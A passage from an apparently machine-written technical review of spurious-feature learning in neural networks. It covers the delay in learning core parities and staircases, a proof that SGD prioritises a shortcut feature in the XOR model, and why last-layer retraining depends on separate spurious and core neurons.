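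It also helps explain why simpler spurious functions cause longer delays. Suppose the core function takes 100 epochs to learn at full gradient, with progress accumulating evenly. If the model learns the spurious function in 10 epochs at p = 0.9, the remaining 90 epochs' worth of progress takes 90/0.36 = 250 epochs, for a total of 260. If the spurious function takes 50 epochs to learn, the total is 189, and if it takes 90, the total is 118.

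This calculation gives only a modest delay when the two functions are about equally hard, but the delay in the experiments was substantial. Part of the difference may be that the calculation does not include the time the core score takes to exceed the spurious score, which must happen before the network classifies minority strings correctly.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two causes for the threshold in p. The spurious gradient may exceed the core gradient only above some value of p, and spurious neurons may be harder to unlearn when p is high. The first doesn't explain the observed threshold near 0.8 for parities. With n = 25, the spurious gap already exceeds the core gap above p = 0.58 for degrees 4 and 6, and above p = 0.51 for degrees 4 and 10. The slowdown in the table varies smoothly with p, without a threshold. It stays below 1.6 up to p = 0.8 and then climbs to 25, so it would look flat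 and then steep on a plot.

The same loss weights explain why a delay turns into poor robustness on a fixed dataset. When the core signal is multiplied by 4p(1 − p), so is the variance of the gradient across examples. The number of examples needed to detect a signal is proportional to the variance divided by the signal squared, so it is multiplied by 1/(4p(1 − p)), which is 2.8 at p = 0.9 and 25 at p = 0.99. A network with an endless supply of strings can make up for this by training longer, but one with 20,000 strings may not have enough data to find the core entries before it starts memorizing.

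The derivation of 4p(1 − p) assumes that the network has already split cleanly into two parts, one that computes the spurious function at exactly the log-odds and one that outputs approximately zero and has not learned anything yet. The experiments found largely separate groups of neurons for the spurious and core functions, but Qiu and colleagues don't prove that training produces the split. They also train both layers together in the experiments and one at a time in the proof, so no single argument covers all of training.

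*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives a complete proof for the simplest case, a degree-2 core parity and a single-entry spurious feature. It also supports the factor with a separate argument. In an idealized single neuron whose spurious weight has reached equilibrium, the core weight grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). The extra logarithm appears because learning the spurious feature enlarges the neuron's output weight, which makes the core weight grow faster.

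### Staircases and the search for minority examples

Many methods for reducing reliance on a spurious feature work without group labels by looking at the mistakes of a partly trained network. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network from the start on a dataset in which those examples appear many times.

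The method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It still needs a validation set with group labels to choose the number of steps and copies. It is based on the observation that networks of limited capacity tend to fit the groups with an easy spurious correlation but not the others.

Parities of degree 4 and 10 suit the method well because the network computes only the spurious parity for a long period, so its mistakes are exactly the minority examples. With 60,000 strings at p = 0.9, it makes 6,000 mistakes, and including each of them nine times makes the two groups equal in size.

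Staircases don't have such a period. Each term of a thresholded staircase has the same correlation with the output, about 0.31 for degree 7 and 0.21 for degree 14. If the spurious function has degree 7, the core function has degree 14, and p = 0.9, the first spurious entry has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25 with the label, and the first core entry has a correlation of 0.21. Both weights start growing immediately, at similar speeds, and each helps the next entry of its own staircase. The first spurious entry has the larger correlation only when p is above about 0.84, so for staircases the crossing that Qiu and colleagues propose does fall near the observed threshold.

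Their hardest staircase test used degrees 10 and 14, with 60,000 strings and p = 0.9. In this test, the first entries of the two functions have nearly the same correlation with the label, about 0.2. A partly trained network has learned something about both functions and makes mistakes in both groups.

Qiu and colleagues used the Jaccard score to measure how well the mistakes identify the minority. This is the number of examples that are both misclassified and in the minority, divided by the number that are misclassified, in the minority, or both. Suppose a partly trained network classifies 90% of majority strings and 40% of minority strings correctly. It misclassifies 5,400 of the 54,000 majority strings and 3,600 of the 6,000 minority strings, so the Jaccard score is 3,600/(5,400 + 6,000) = 0.32. Including each misclassified string five times raises the minority's share of the data from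 10% to 21%. More copies cannot raise it above 40%, because the minority makes up only 40% of the mistakes.

On the hard staircase, the highest Jaccard score at any stopping time was below 0.5. The same was true of a hard version of Dominoes, with cats and dogs as the core feature, trucks and cars as the spurious one, and p = 0.95. When Qiu and colleagues retrained with the best inferred groups, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase and 53% on the images. They also compared the final networks on balanced data, shown here as accuracies:

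| | Trained without the correlation | ERM | Four debiasing methods | ERM with the last layer refit on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 88% | 78% | 35–64% | 81% |
| Hard Dominoes | 85% | 69% | 39–58% | 78% |

All four methods did worse than leaving the ERM network unchanged. One plausible reason is that they give more weight to majority strings that are hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious function, and less to the many other strings from which the network would have learned the core function. Refitting the last layer helped in both cases, but the networks still did much worse than those trained without the correlation.

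A better stopping time wouldn't solve the problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that the first network has to train at least until the spurious feature dominates, since earlier mistakes may have little to do with the minority group. In the staircase case, the network has already partly learned the core function by then. Ranking examples by loss works somewhat better, because minority examples tend to have high losses, but without group labels it isn't obvious how many of the top-ranked examples to select.

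It is less clear how often real data resemble the staircase. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircase learning curves look more like those of real datasets, and they report poor Jaccard scores on the real datasets they tested. But Liu and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on all four of their datasets, including two of real text. The second network can improve even when the Jaccard score is low, because it benefits whenever minority examples are more common among the mistakes than in the data as a whole. The hard staircase is also deliberately unfavourable, because its two functions are almost equally difficult.

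Fazla and Hashemi's method relies on the same order of learning and tries to strengthen it. They train a first network on the spurious feature by upweighting the lowest-loss examples after every epoch. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed, and use the two networks' losses to score how difficult each example's spurious and core features are. ERM on 10% of the Waterbirds training images, chosen with these scores, had a worst-group accuracy about 11% higher than standard ERM. In Waterbirds, networks learn the background long before the bird. On a staircase, the lowest-loss examples would be easy for both functions, so the first network would probably learn part of the core function too.

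## A proof from initialization: XOR with a linear spurious feature

No single argument covers all of training for the Boolean features of *Complexity Matters*. In June 2026, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar published *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which gives a proof that runs from the random starting weights to the test accuracy of each group. The proof covers a very small case, where the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two input entries and a third entry is the spurious feature.

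Earlier proofs simplified either the network or its training. Chen and colleagues and Deng and colleagues fixed the output weights, Bombari and Mondelli fixed the first layer, and Qiu and colleagues trained one layer at a time and did not derive the final test error. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* lets both layers train, but it uses squared loss and approximates early training by a linear model of the input, which would miss XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar keep the network nonlinear and train both layers at once with ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss.

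### The data and the network

An input x has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they are equal. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with the label on its own. The third entry $x_3$ equals the label with probability p, the majority share, so its correlation with the label is 2p − 1. The other d − 3 entries are random and irrelevant.

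The network has m neurons with the ReLU activation σ:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each weight vector $w_j$ starts in a random direction with length θ, and each output weight $a_j$ starts at +θ or −θ. Every step uses a new batch of B examples. The loss is twice the usual logistic loss, which only changes the unit of time. One unit of time is 1/η steps, where η is the step size, so it is 20 steps at η = 0.05.

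Four neurons are enough to compute the label exactly:

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(x_1-x_2)+\sigma(x_2-x_1)-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(-x_1-x_2)\big].$$

The neurons with positive output weights point along (1, −1) or its opposite in the first two entries, and those with negative output weights point along (1, 1) or its opposite. This suggests a way to measure progress. The weight vector of any neuron splits into four perpendicular parts:

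- the core part, of length c, which lies along (1, −1) if the output weight is positive and along (1, 1) if it is negative,
- the opposing part, which lies along the other of those two directions and favours the wrong label,
- the spurious part, which is the weight s on $x_3$,
- the irrelevant part, of length g, which contains the weights on the remaining entries.

At the start, g is almost equal to θ, and the other three parts have a size of about θ/√d each.

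### XOR on its own

LaBonte and Muthukumar build on *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023), which studies the same network without a spurious feature. Glasgow proved that minibatch SGD reaches a test loss close to zero within a constant times log(d)/η steps, using about d examples in total, up to powers of log d. Kernel methods, which include networks whose weights hardly move, need on the order of d² examples for this task.

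Training takes log(d)/η steps because the core part starts small and has to grow exponentially. Consider an input and a copy of it with the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ both flipped, which has the same label. If a neuron fires on both, their contributions to the gradient on its core part cancel. The gradient on the core part therefore comes only from inputs where the flip switches the neuron on or off, which requires the core part to outweigh the rest of the neuron's input. For a random starting vector, the probability of this is about 11% at d = 100 and 1.1% at d = 10,000.

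The probability is proportional to c, so the growth compounds. Glasgow's formula for the gradient gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.4$ per unit of time. At d = 10,000, the core part must grow a hundredfold to match the rest of the neuron, which takes about 11.5 units of time.

Glasgow shows that the neurons with a large core part then outgrow all the others, because their input and output weights speed up each other's growth. It is enough for a tenth of the neurons to have a large core part in each of the four directions.

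### The theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar's Theorem 3.2 concerns the same network after the spurious entry has been added to the data. It requires the following, where K is a large constant and "≪" means that the ratio of the two sides goes to zero as d grows:

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Step size | log(d)/d^K ≪ η ≪ 1/log³(d) |
| Number of neurons | log⁵(d) ≪ m ≪ d^K |
| Starting scale | 1/d^(K/2) ≪ θ ≪ 1/log^(5K)(d) |
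| Batch size | B ≫ d log⁶(d)/θ² |
| Minority share | 1 − p ≪ 1/log(d) |

Then, with probability at least $1-d^{-K}$, the network's accuracy is at least $1-d^{-K}$ on majority examples and at most $d^{-K}$ on minority examples. As $d$ grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%.

The length of the run depends on the starting scale θ. If θ is one over a power of log d, the result holds after about log(d)/(η log log d) steps, and the total number of examples matches Glasgow's up to powers of log d. If θ is one over a power of d, the result holds after about log(d)/η steps, the same order as Glasgow's, but the batch size must be a larger power of d. The network then trains on far more data than XOR alone requires and still doesn't learn it, although the smaller starting weights also slow the learning of XOR.

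Neither theorem specifies its constants, so the comparison is only between orders of growth and doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR after, say, ten times as many steps.

The condition on the minority share is the most restrictive. A fixed share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, never satisfies it, because 1/log(d) eventually falls below any fixed number. Theorem 4.3 in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* has a stronger requirement, that the minority share falls like a power of the number of training examples. The minority is still large in number under LaBonte and Muthukumar's condition. For example, if its share is 1/log²(d), each batch contains more than d minority examples.

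The proof seems to need the other conditions more than the network does. Taken literally, they would require more than 2,000 neurons and batches of about ten billion examples at d = 100 and θ = 0.01. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation at those values, with p = 0.9, used 10 neurons and batches of 5,000 and still went through the phases in the proof.

### The signs align and the spurious weight takes off

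Early in training the network's output is close to zero, every example has nearly the same weight in the gradient, and the neurons evolve almost independently. During this period the proof tracks the spurious and core parts of each neuron with two recurrences:

$$\Delta s\approx\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,\mathrm{sgn}(a)\,\big(|s|+\theta\big),\qquad \Delta c\;\lesssim\;\eta\Big(c+\frac{\theta\log^{K}d}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

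The factor p − ½ is the contribution of the majority minus that of the minority. Discarding majority examples lowers p, which slows this growth from a rate of 0.4 at p = 0.9 to 0.1 at p = 0.6. The sign of the output weight a determines the direction in which s moves. If a is positive, the neuron raises the score whenever it fires, so firing when $x_3$ is +1 reduces the loss, and gradient descent increases s.

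About half the neurons start with the wrong sign of s, so their s has to pass through zero. The distance to zero is only about θ/√d and the speed is about θ(p − ½), so at d = 100 and p = 0.9 this takes about a quarter of a unit of time, or five steps at η = 0.05. The proof allows $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}\,/\eta$ steps for all neurons to align. The output weights never change sign.

The term |s| + θ approximates the size of the output weight, which stays almost equal to the length of the neuron's weight vector. The exact length is the square root of the sum of squares, which differs from |s| + θ by a factor of at most √2. The |s| makes the growth exponential. The θ gives the spurious weight a head start, because s moves at a speed of order θ from the first step even though s itself is only about θ/√d. The matching term for the core part is smaller by a factor of √d, up to powers of log d. After about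 log log(d)/η steps, every neuron's spurious weight exceeds its other parts by a power of log d, and the network's output has the same sign as $x_3$ for almost every input.

The core recurrence is only an upper bound, and a generous one. In their Lemma B.1, LaBonte and Muthukumar give the gradient exactly, in terms of the probability that flipping $x_1$ and $x_2$ switches the neuron on or off. A large spurious weight makes such switches rare, because $x_3$ then determines almost by itself whether the neuron fires. If we approximate the irrelevant input by a normal distribution, with density φ, and let τ be time in units of 1/η steps, the lemma gives

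$$\frac{dc}{d\tau}=\frac{|a|}{g}\,\phi\!\Big(\frac sg\Big)\,c,\qquad \frac{ds}{d\tau}=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,|a| .$$

Dividing one by the other removes both |a| and time. The growth of ln c per unit of s/g is φ(s/g)/(p − ½), and the area under φ from zero to infinity is ½. So while s grows from zero to any size, the core part of the same neuron grows by a factor of at most

$$e^{1/(2p-1)},$$

which is 3.5 at p = 0.9 and 2.8 at p = 0.99. The table shows the result for d = 10,000 and p = 0.9, with all weights in multiples of θ.

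| Time (units) | Spurious weight | Core part | Core part if there were no spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.035 | 0.54 |

LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the core feature at this stage as slow but not yet suppressed. Their proof replaces the shrinking factor φ with a constant, which gives a weaker bound that is sufficient for their purposes. The calculation suggests suppression inside each neuron starts as soon as the neuron's spurious weight exceeds the size of its irrelevant part. It assumes the network's output is still close to zero, which is true at these times only if θ is well below 0.01.

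The rapid growth also makes the proof harder. Glasgow could treat the network's output as close to zero for about log(d)/η steps. Here that approximation fails after log log(d)/η steps, when most of the training run remains.

### The spurious feature fits the majority

From this point the proof follows the margins. On an input with $x_3=+1$, only the neurons with positive output weights fire, and each contributes about s² to the sum. The margin of a majority example is therefore close to $\bar\gamma$, half the average of s² over all neurons, and the margin of a minority example is close to $-\bar\gamma$. With $q(\gamma)=1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, the probability that the network assigns to its own prediction is $q(\bar\gamma)$, and the spurious recurrence becomes

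$$\Delta s\approx\eta\,s\,\big(p-q(\bar\gamma)\big).$$

Majority examples pull the spurious weight s up with strength p(1 − q), and minority examples pull it down with strength (1 − p)q, so the net upward pull is p − q. The weight keeps growing as long as q, the network's confidence in $x_3$, is below p, the share of examples on which $x_3$ agrees with the label.

Growth slows sharply as $\bar\gamma$ rises. If p is so close to 1 that we can ignore the minority, raising $\bar\gamma$ from 1 to 2 takes about 1.9 units of time, and from 5 to 6 about 23. The proof ends the run when $\bar\gamma$ reaches the order of log log d. This takes about log(1/θ) units for the initial growth from a small scale, plus about log(d)/log log(d) units for the slow climb at the end. The theorem has two regimes because of these two terms.

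Meanwhile the core part obeys

$$\Delta c\;\lesssim\;\eta\,e^{-\kappa\bar\gamma}\,\max(s^2)\,c\;+\;\frac{\eta\,\theta}{\sqrt d\,\log d},$$

where κ is a constant below 1 and the maximum is over the neurons. The second term is sampling noise, and the large batches in the theorem's conditions keep it this small. The first term comes from the flipped pairs. A neuron with a large spurious weight fires on both versions of an input, so their pulls on its core part cancel except for a difference in their loss weights. By now the loss weights of majority examples are all close to 0 and those of minority examples are all close to their maximum, so the two versions of an input have almost identical weights. The difference is of order $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ times the effect of the core parts on the score, and the neuron's own output weight multiplies it again. This gives the factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}s^2c$,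 up to the constant κ.

At each step, the squared spurious weight s² rises by about $\eta\,e^{-\bar\gamma}s^2$, and the relative growth of the core part c is at most the same amount. Summed over the whole run, ln c therefore rises by at most a constant times the final value of s². That value is of order log log d, so c grows by at most a power of log d, when it needed to grow by a factor of about √d. At the end of the run, the spurious weight is of order $\sqrt{\log\log d}$, while the core part is still at θ/√d times a power of log d.

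### Why a fixed minority share is different

The proof uses the near-perfect correlation in only one place. The spurious recurrence has an equilibrium at $q(\bar\gamma)=p$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). If 1 − p falls faster than 1/log(d), the equilibrium lies above log log d, so the spurious weight is still growing when the run ends. If p is fixed, the equilibrium is a constant that the network reaches well before the run ends. The argument for exponential suppression then fails, because $\bar\gamma$ stops rising and $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ stops falling. The early phase of the proof still holds, so the network first learns to predict from $x_3$ at any fixed p above ½.

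LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the spurious weight then overshoots its equilibrium. The right-hand side of the recurrence turns negative, s shrinks geometrically, and the core feature can grow because it is suppressed less. In their simulations with d = 100, 10 neurons and a larger minority share, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons acquired a large core component around step 500.

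The overshoot doesn't follow from the recurrence, though. As $\bar\gamma$ approaches the log-odds, the growth of s slows to zero, and with a small step size s never crosses its equilibrium. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's own lemma for a simplified neuron, the approach is monotonic. Their analysis for that lemma suggests another cause of the fall, which is that a growing core feature pushes the spurious weight below its equilibrium because examples that the core feature fits no longer pull s upwards. The decline of the spurious weight may therefore be partly an effect of learning XOR as well as a cause of it.

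In these simulations, different neurons learn the core and spurious features, and a neuron with a large part along one feature has a small part along the other. The number of core neurons grows with the minority share, but the spurious neurons remain even after the network has learned XOR. The minority margins are strongly negative when the minority share is small. At larger shares they eventually become positive, and the network classifies both groups perfectly.

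A proof for fixed p would need new tools, because the later phase of the existing proof relies on the majority and minority margins being equal and opposite. In simulations, this fails at larger minority shares. LaBonte and Muthukumar propose studying infinitely wide networks, where a proof can track the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron separately.

### How long the core feature takes to overtake

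In place of such a proof, they analyse an idealized single neuron. It has a core part c and a spurious weight s, and its output weight equals s. Its margins are s(c + s) on the majority and s(c − s) on the minority. In continuous time,

$$\frac{dc}{d\tau}=s^2\,\big[p\,q(-\gamma_{\text{maj}})+(1-p)\,q(-\gamma_{\text{min}})\big]\,c,\qquad \frac{ds}{d\tau}=s\,\big[p\,q(-\gamma_{\text{maj}})-(1-p)\,q(-\gamma_{\text{min}})\big].$$

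Both groups help the core part, so their loss weights add up. For the spurious weight they pull in opposite directions.

Lemma 5.1 has two parts. Without a core part, s settles at √γ*, where γ* = ln(p/(1 − p)). If s starts there, c starts at a small value c₀, and we ignore the effect of c on the margins, then c grows exponentially at the rate

$$R=2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*,$$

and it catches up with s at time

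$$\tau^*=\frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/c_0)}{R}.$$

At p = 0.9, for example, γ* = ln 9 = 2.20, so s = 1.48 and R = 0.18 × 2.20 = 0.40. Starting from c₀ = 0.01, the core part has to grow 148-fold to reach s. Since ln 148 = 5.0, it overtakes after 5.0/0.40 ≈ 13 units of time.

| p | Spurious weight at equilibrium | Growth rate of the core part | Time to overtake from c₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 21 |
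| 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |

Above p = 0.9, the time rises steeply because each tenfold cut in the minority share lowers the loss weights about tenfold, and the larger output weight only partly compensates. The starting value also matters more at high p. Starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 6 time units at p = 0.9 and 167 at p = 0.999.

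The long time at p = 0.6 is an artefact of the idealization, in which the neuron's output weight equals its spurious weight. A weak correlation therefore keeps the output weight small and slows all learning. The formula's time goes to infinity as p approaches ½, but Glasgow proved that a network with no spurious correlation learns XOR in about log d units of time.

The formula also connects the theorem with the case of fixed p. A realistic c₀ is about θ/√d, so the numerator of τ* grows like log d. If p is fixed, the denominator is constant, and the core feature overtakes after a time of order log d, as it does for XOR alone. If the minority share shrinks, R shrinks with it and the ratio of τ* to log d grows without limit, so the training run in the theorem ends before the core feature overtakes. For a minority share of 1/log²(d), the formula gives a time longer than log d by a factor of about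 log²(d)/log log(d). If the formula holds in that regime, which nobody has proved, the core feature in Theorem 3.2 would still overtake, but later by a factor of a few powers of log d.

Ignoring the effect of c on the margins introduces little error, since c is small until shortly before it catches up. Starting at the equilibrium also leaves out the time s takes to reach it, which LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate separately. With their simulation settings at p = 0.9, the two periods add up to roughly 650 steps, the same order as the 500 or so steps in the simulations with more minority examples.

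The equation for c is a more serious weakness. In the idealized neuron, the core part grows as fast as the proof's upper bound allows, but in a real neuron with a large spurious weight it probably grows more slowly. If such a neuron has a positive output weight, it fires only when $x_3=+1$. Minority examples with the label +1 have $x_3=-1$, so they don't activate the neuron and can't strengthen its core part. Majority examples with the label +1 do activate it, but their effects on the core part nearly cancel in pairs. The small remainder works against the core feature, because the version of the input that the core parts already favour has the lower loss weight. This agrees with the simulations, where the neurons that learned XOR were not the ones that held the spurious feature. The lemma is best taken as a rough estimate of how the delay depends on p, not as a description of how any one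 neuron learns XOR.

### Does ERM learn the core feature anyway?

At the end of the run in Theorem 3.2, the network hasn't learned the core feature in any of the usual senses. Its core parts have grown by at most a power of log d, and its minority accuracy is close to zero. Refitting the last layer wouldn't help, because $x_3$ alone determines which neurons fire. For each value of $x_3$, the representation is therefore a linear function of the input, and XOR is not linear. Kirichenko and colleagues' account, in which ERM finds the core feature and underweights it, is wrong for this network at this point in training.

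They had allowed for exceptions of this kind, though. A single entry is much easier to learn than an XOR hidden among d entries, and the correlation approaches perfect as d grows because the minority share vanishes. The theorem makes the exception precise and shows how it arises. It doesn't refute the general claim, since it covers only a finite training run and doesn't apply to any fixed value of p.

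For fixed p, the evidence favours the claim but is weaker. It consists of small simulations, the idealized lemma, and the Boolean experiments. In those experiments, a strong correlation delayed learning of the core parity, consistent with the factor 4p(1 − p), but the network still learned it.

As in those experiments, eventual learning depends on a supply of fresh examples. The proof also relies on Boolean inputs, which allow exact formulas for the gradients, and covers only one core feature and one spurious feature. The spurious weight's head start comes from random initialization, so the theorem has little bearing on a pretrained network fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

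## Separate neurons, and why last-layer retraining depends on them

Last-layer retraining changes only the weight on each entry of the representation. It therefore works only if the core and spurious features lie in different directions of the representation, so that a linear map can raise the weight of one without raising the weight of the other. The simplest way to meet this requirement is for the network to use separate neurons for the two features.

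The theoretical models differ on whether training produces such directions. In the linear network of Ye and colleagues, the hidden units learn nearly the same mixture of features, and separating them amplifies the noise. The filters in Chen and colleagues' network also all learn one mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume separable directions when they treat frozen features as a linear function of the underlying variables. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that their XOR network has no usable core direction when the minority share vanishes, although separate neurons learned the two features in their simulations with more minority examples. Most of the direct evidence for separate neurons comes from experiments in *Complexity Matters*.

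### Two groups of neurons

Qiu and colleagues tracked the input weights of individual neurons during training on Boolean strings with p = 0.9. Some neurons developed large weights on the spurious entries early and kept them. Other neurons later learned the core function. The same split appeared in a four-layer network trained on staircase functions, where core neurons in one layer relied mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

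The spurious group persisted only when the correlation was strong. At high p, its weights stayed large through long training, even with a weight penalty, and a linear map could still decode the spurious feature. At p of about 0.6, its weights shrank and the spurious feature became harder to decode as the network learned the core function.

To see how retraining works, Qiu and colleagues compared the average last-layer weights of the two groups before and after a refit:

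| | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Ratio | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ERM | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Refit on data with the original correlation | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Refit on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

Refitting shrank all the weights, so the ratio of core to spurious weights matters more than their sizes. On balanced data the spurious weights fell almost to zero. The ratio of 57 is imprecise because the spurious weight is rounded to 0.01, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 38 to 115.

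Neurons in image networks have no labelled inputs, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. They then counted the entries of the representation that received large weights in each refit and in both. The last column below gives the expected overlap if the two sets were chosen at random from the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 representation.

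| Dataset | Core entries | Spurious entries | Shared | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Qiu and colleagues read the small overlap as a sign of two distinct subnetworks, but random choices would overlap about as little. Their other test, which removed the shared entries, is more informative. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points for either feature, so a linear map can recover each feature without those entries. The core entries may still contain information about the background, and *Deep Attention Reweighting* found that single units often encode both features.

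### Why the spurious weight stays positive

Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a simplified network whose score is $\gamma_c f_c(x)+\gamma_s f_s(x)$, where $f_c$ and $f_s$ are the core and spurious functions. A majority example then has margin $\gamma_c+\gamma_s$ and a minority example $\gamma_c-\gamma_s$. With the logistic loss ℓ, the average loss is

$$L=p\,\ell(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)+(1-p)\,\ell(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

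At any finite core margin $\gamma_c$, if $\gamma_s$ were zero, every example would have the same margin and the same influence on the gradient. When p is above 1/2, the majority is larger, so the net gradient would push $\gamma_s$ up. The best spurious margin is therefore positive.

Setting the derivative to zero and writing r = p/(1 − p) gives

$$e^{\gamma_s}=\frac{(r-1)+\sqrt{(r-1)^2+4r\,e^{2\gamma_c}}}{2\,e^{\gamma_c}}.$$

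At p = 0.9, r is 9. For a core margin of 1, the right-hand side is (8 + 18.2)/5.44 = 4.81, so the best spurious margin is ln 4.81 = 1.57. For a core margin of 3, the best spurious margin is 1.16. The table gives the values for other cases.

| p | Core margin 0 | Core margin 1 | Core margin 3 | Limit for a very large core margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
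| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.54 | 2.30 |

Qiu and colleagues state that the spurious margin goes to zero as the core margin grows without limit, but the formula gives a limit of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The spurious weight settles at the same value in the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues. The ratio of the spurious margin to the core margin does go to zero, so the network eventually classifies the minority correctly, once the core margin exceeds the spurious one. This happens at a core margin of 1.42 for p = 0.9 and 2.64 for p = 0.99.

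The model also accounts for several observations about retraining. On balanced data r is 1, so the best spurious margin is zero whatever the core margin. This correction matters most when the core margin is small and p is high, which fits the finding that retraining helped most early in training. In the limit, lowering p in the retraining data from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the spurious margin by 1.2, but lowering p further to 0.8 reduces it by only 0.4. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that a small amount of balanced data gave the largest improvement.

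Even a refit at the original p can help if it makes the core margin larger than ERM did. At p = 0.9, a core margin of 1 is 0.64 times the spurious margin, and a core margin of 3 is 2.6 times the spurious margin. This may partly explain why the ratio rose in the refits on correlated data, though a weight penalty could also have contributed.

The model explains the fading at p = 0.6 less well. As the core margin grows, the best spurious margin falls to half its starting value at every p, so the model predicts a smaller remaining spurious margin at p = 0.6 but not a qualitatively different outcome. The model also describes only the score, and a network could lower the spurious margin by shrinking a last-layer weight without changing the hidden neurons.

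A separate lemma shows that if a hidden neuron's spurious weights are so large that they alone determine whether it fires, the gradient on its core weights is zero. This is because a single entry of a parity is uncorrelated with the parity, so the contributions of different strings cancel. Such a neuron stays a spurious neuron, and in a small network too few neurons may remain to learn the core feature.

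The cancellation depends on the core function being a parity. The first entry of a staircase correlates with the label, so a spurious neuron would keep receiving a gradient towards it. Yet the spurious neurons in the staircase experiments stayed concentrated on the spurious entries, which the lemma doesn't explain.

### How stable the spurious group is

The persistence argument assumes that the network has already split into two parts and that the spurious part stays at its best value. Qiu and colleagues say that proving the parts remain disjoint is especially difficult.

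In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that the part of a network that learns the spurious feature can be unstable. They trained ResNet-18 networks on coloured digits, with shape as the core feature, colour as the spurious one and p = 0.975. During training they sorted the filters in the last convolutional layer by whether they distinguished shapes or colours better. With a learning rate of 0.1, almost all the filters that favoured shape after about ten iterations still did at the end of training, but the filters that favoured colour often lost that preference.

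Their explanation concerns the size of the training steps. A network that predicts from colour alone misclassifies the minority, and large steps quickly make these wrong predictions very confident, so the minority dominates the gradient of the logistic loss. If colour contributes k to the score, the two groups' gradients with respect to k cancel when k equals the log-odds, ln 39 ≈ 3.7. At k = 6, the minority's gradient is ten times larger than the majority's.

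With small steps, k never exceeds 3.7, as in the XOR network. A large step can push k well past 3.7, and the reaction may then undo much of what the colour neurons have learned.

ResNet-18's accuracy on test data without the correlation ranged from 68% to 92% as the learning rate varied from 0.001 to 0.25, and larger rates generally did better. Qiu and colleagues' Boolean experiments used a default rate of 0.0001. Learning rates are not directly comparable between such different networks, but spurious neurons may have persisted in those experiments partly because the steps were small. Barsbey and colleagues assume, as an idealization in one of their proofs, that the core subnetwork has settled and only the spurious one still changes.

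Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also link the training of the spurious neurons to the optimizer. They treat each training example as a player that trains either the core neurons or the spurious ones. An example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss after an update, and examples tend to switch to the strategy with the higher payoff. They prove that all examples end up training the spurious neurons under full-batch gradient descent and the core neurons under mini-batch training.

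The payoffs show why batch size matters. Let x be the share of core-training examples in a batch, $w_1$ and $w_2$ the amounts of training the core and spurious neurons have received, and g the strength of each strategy's side effect on the other group. The payoffs are

$$\text{core: }(1+g w_2-w_1)\big[x-g(1-x)\big],\qquad \text{spurious: }(1-w_2-g w_1)\big[g x+(1-x)\big].$$

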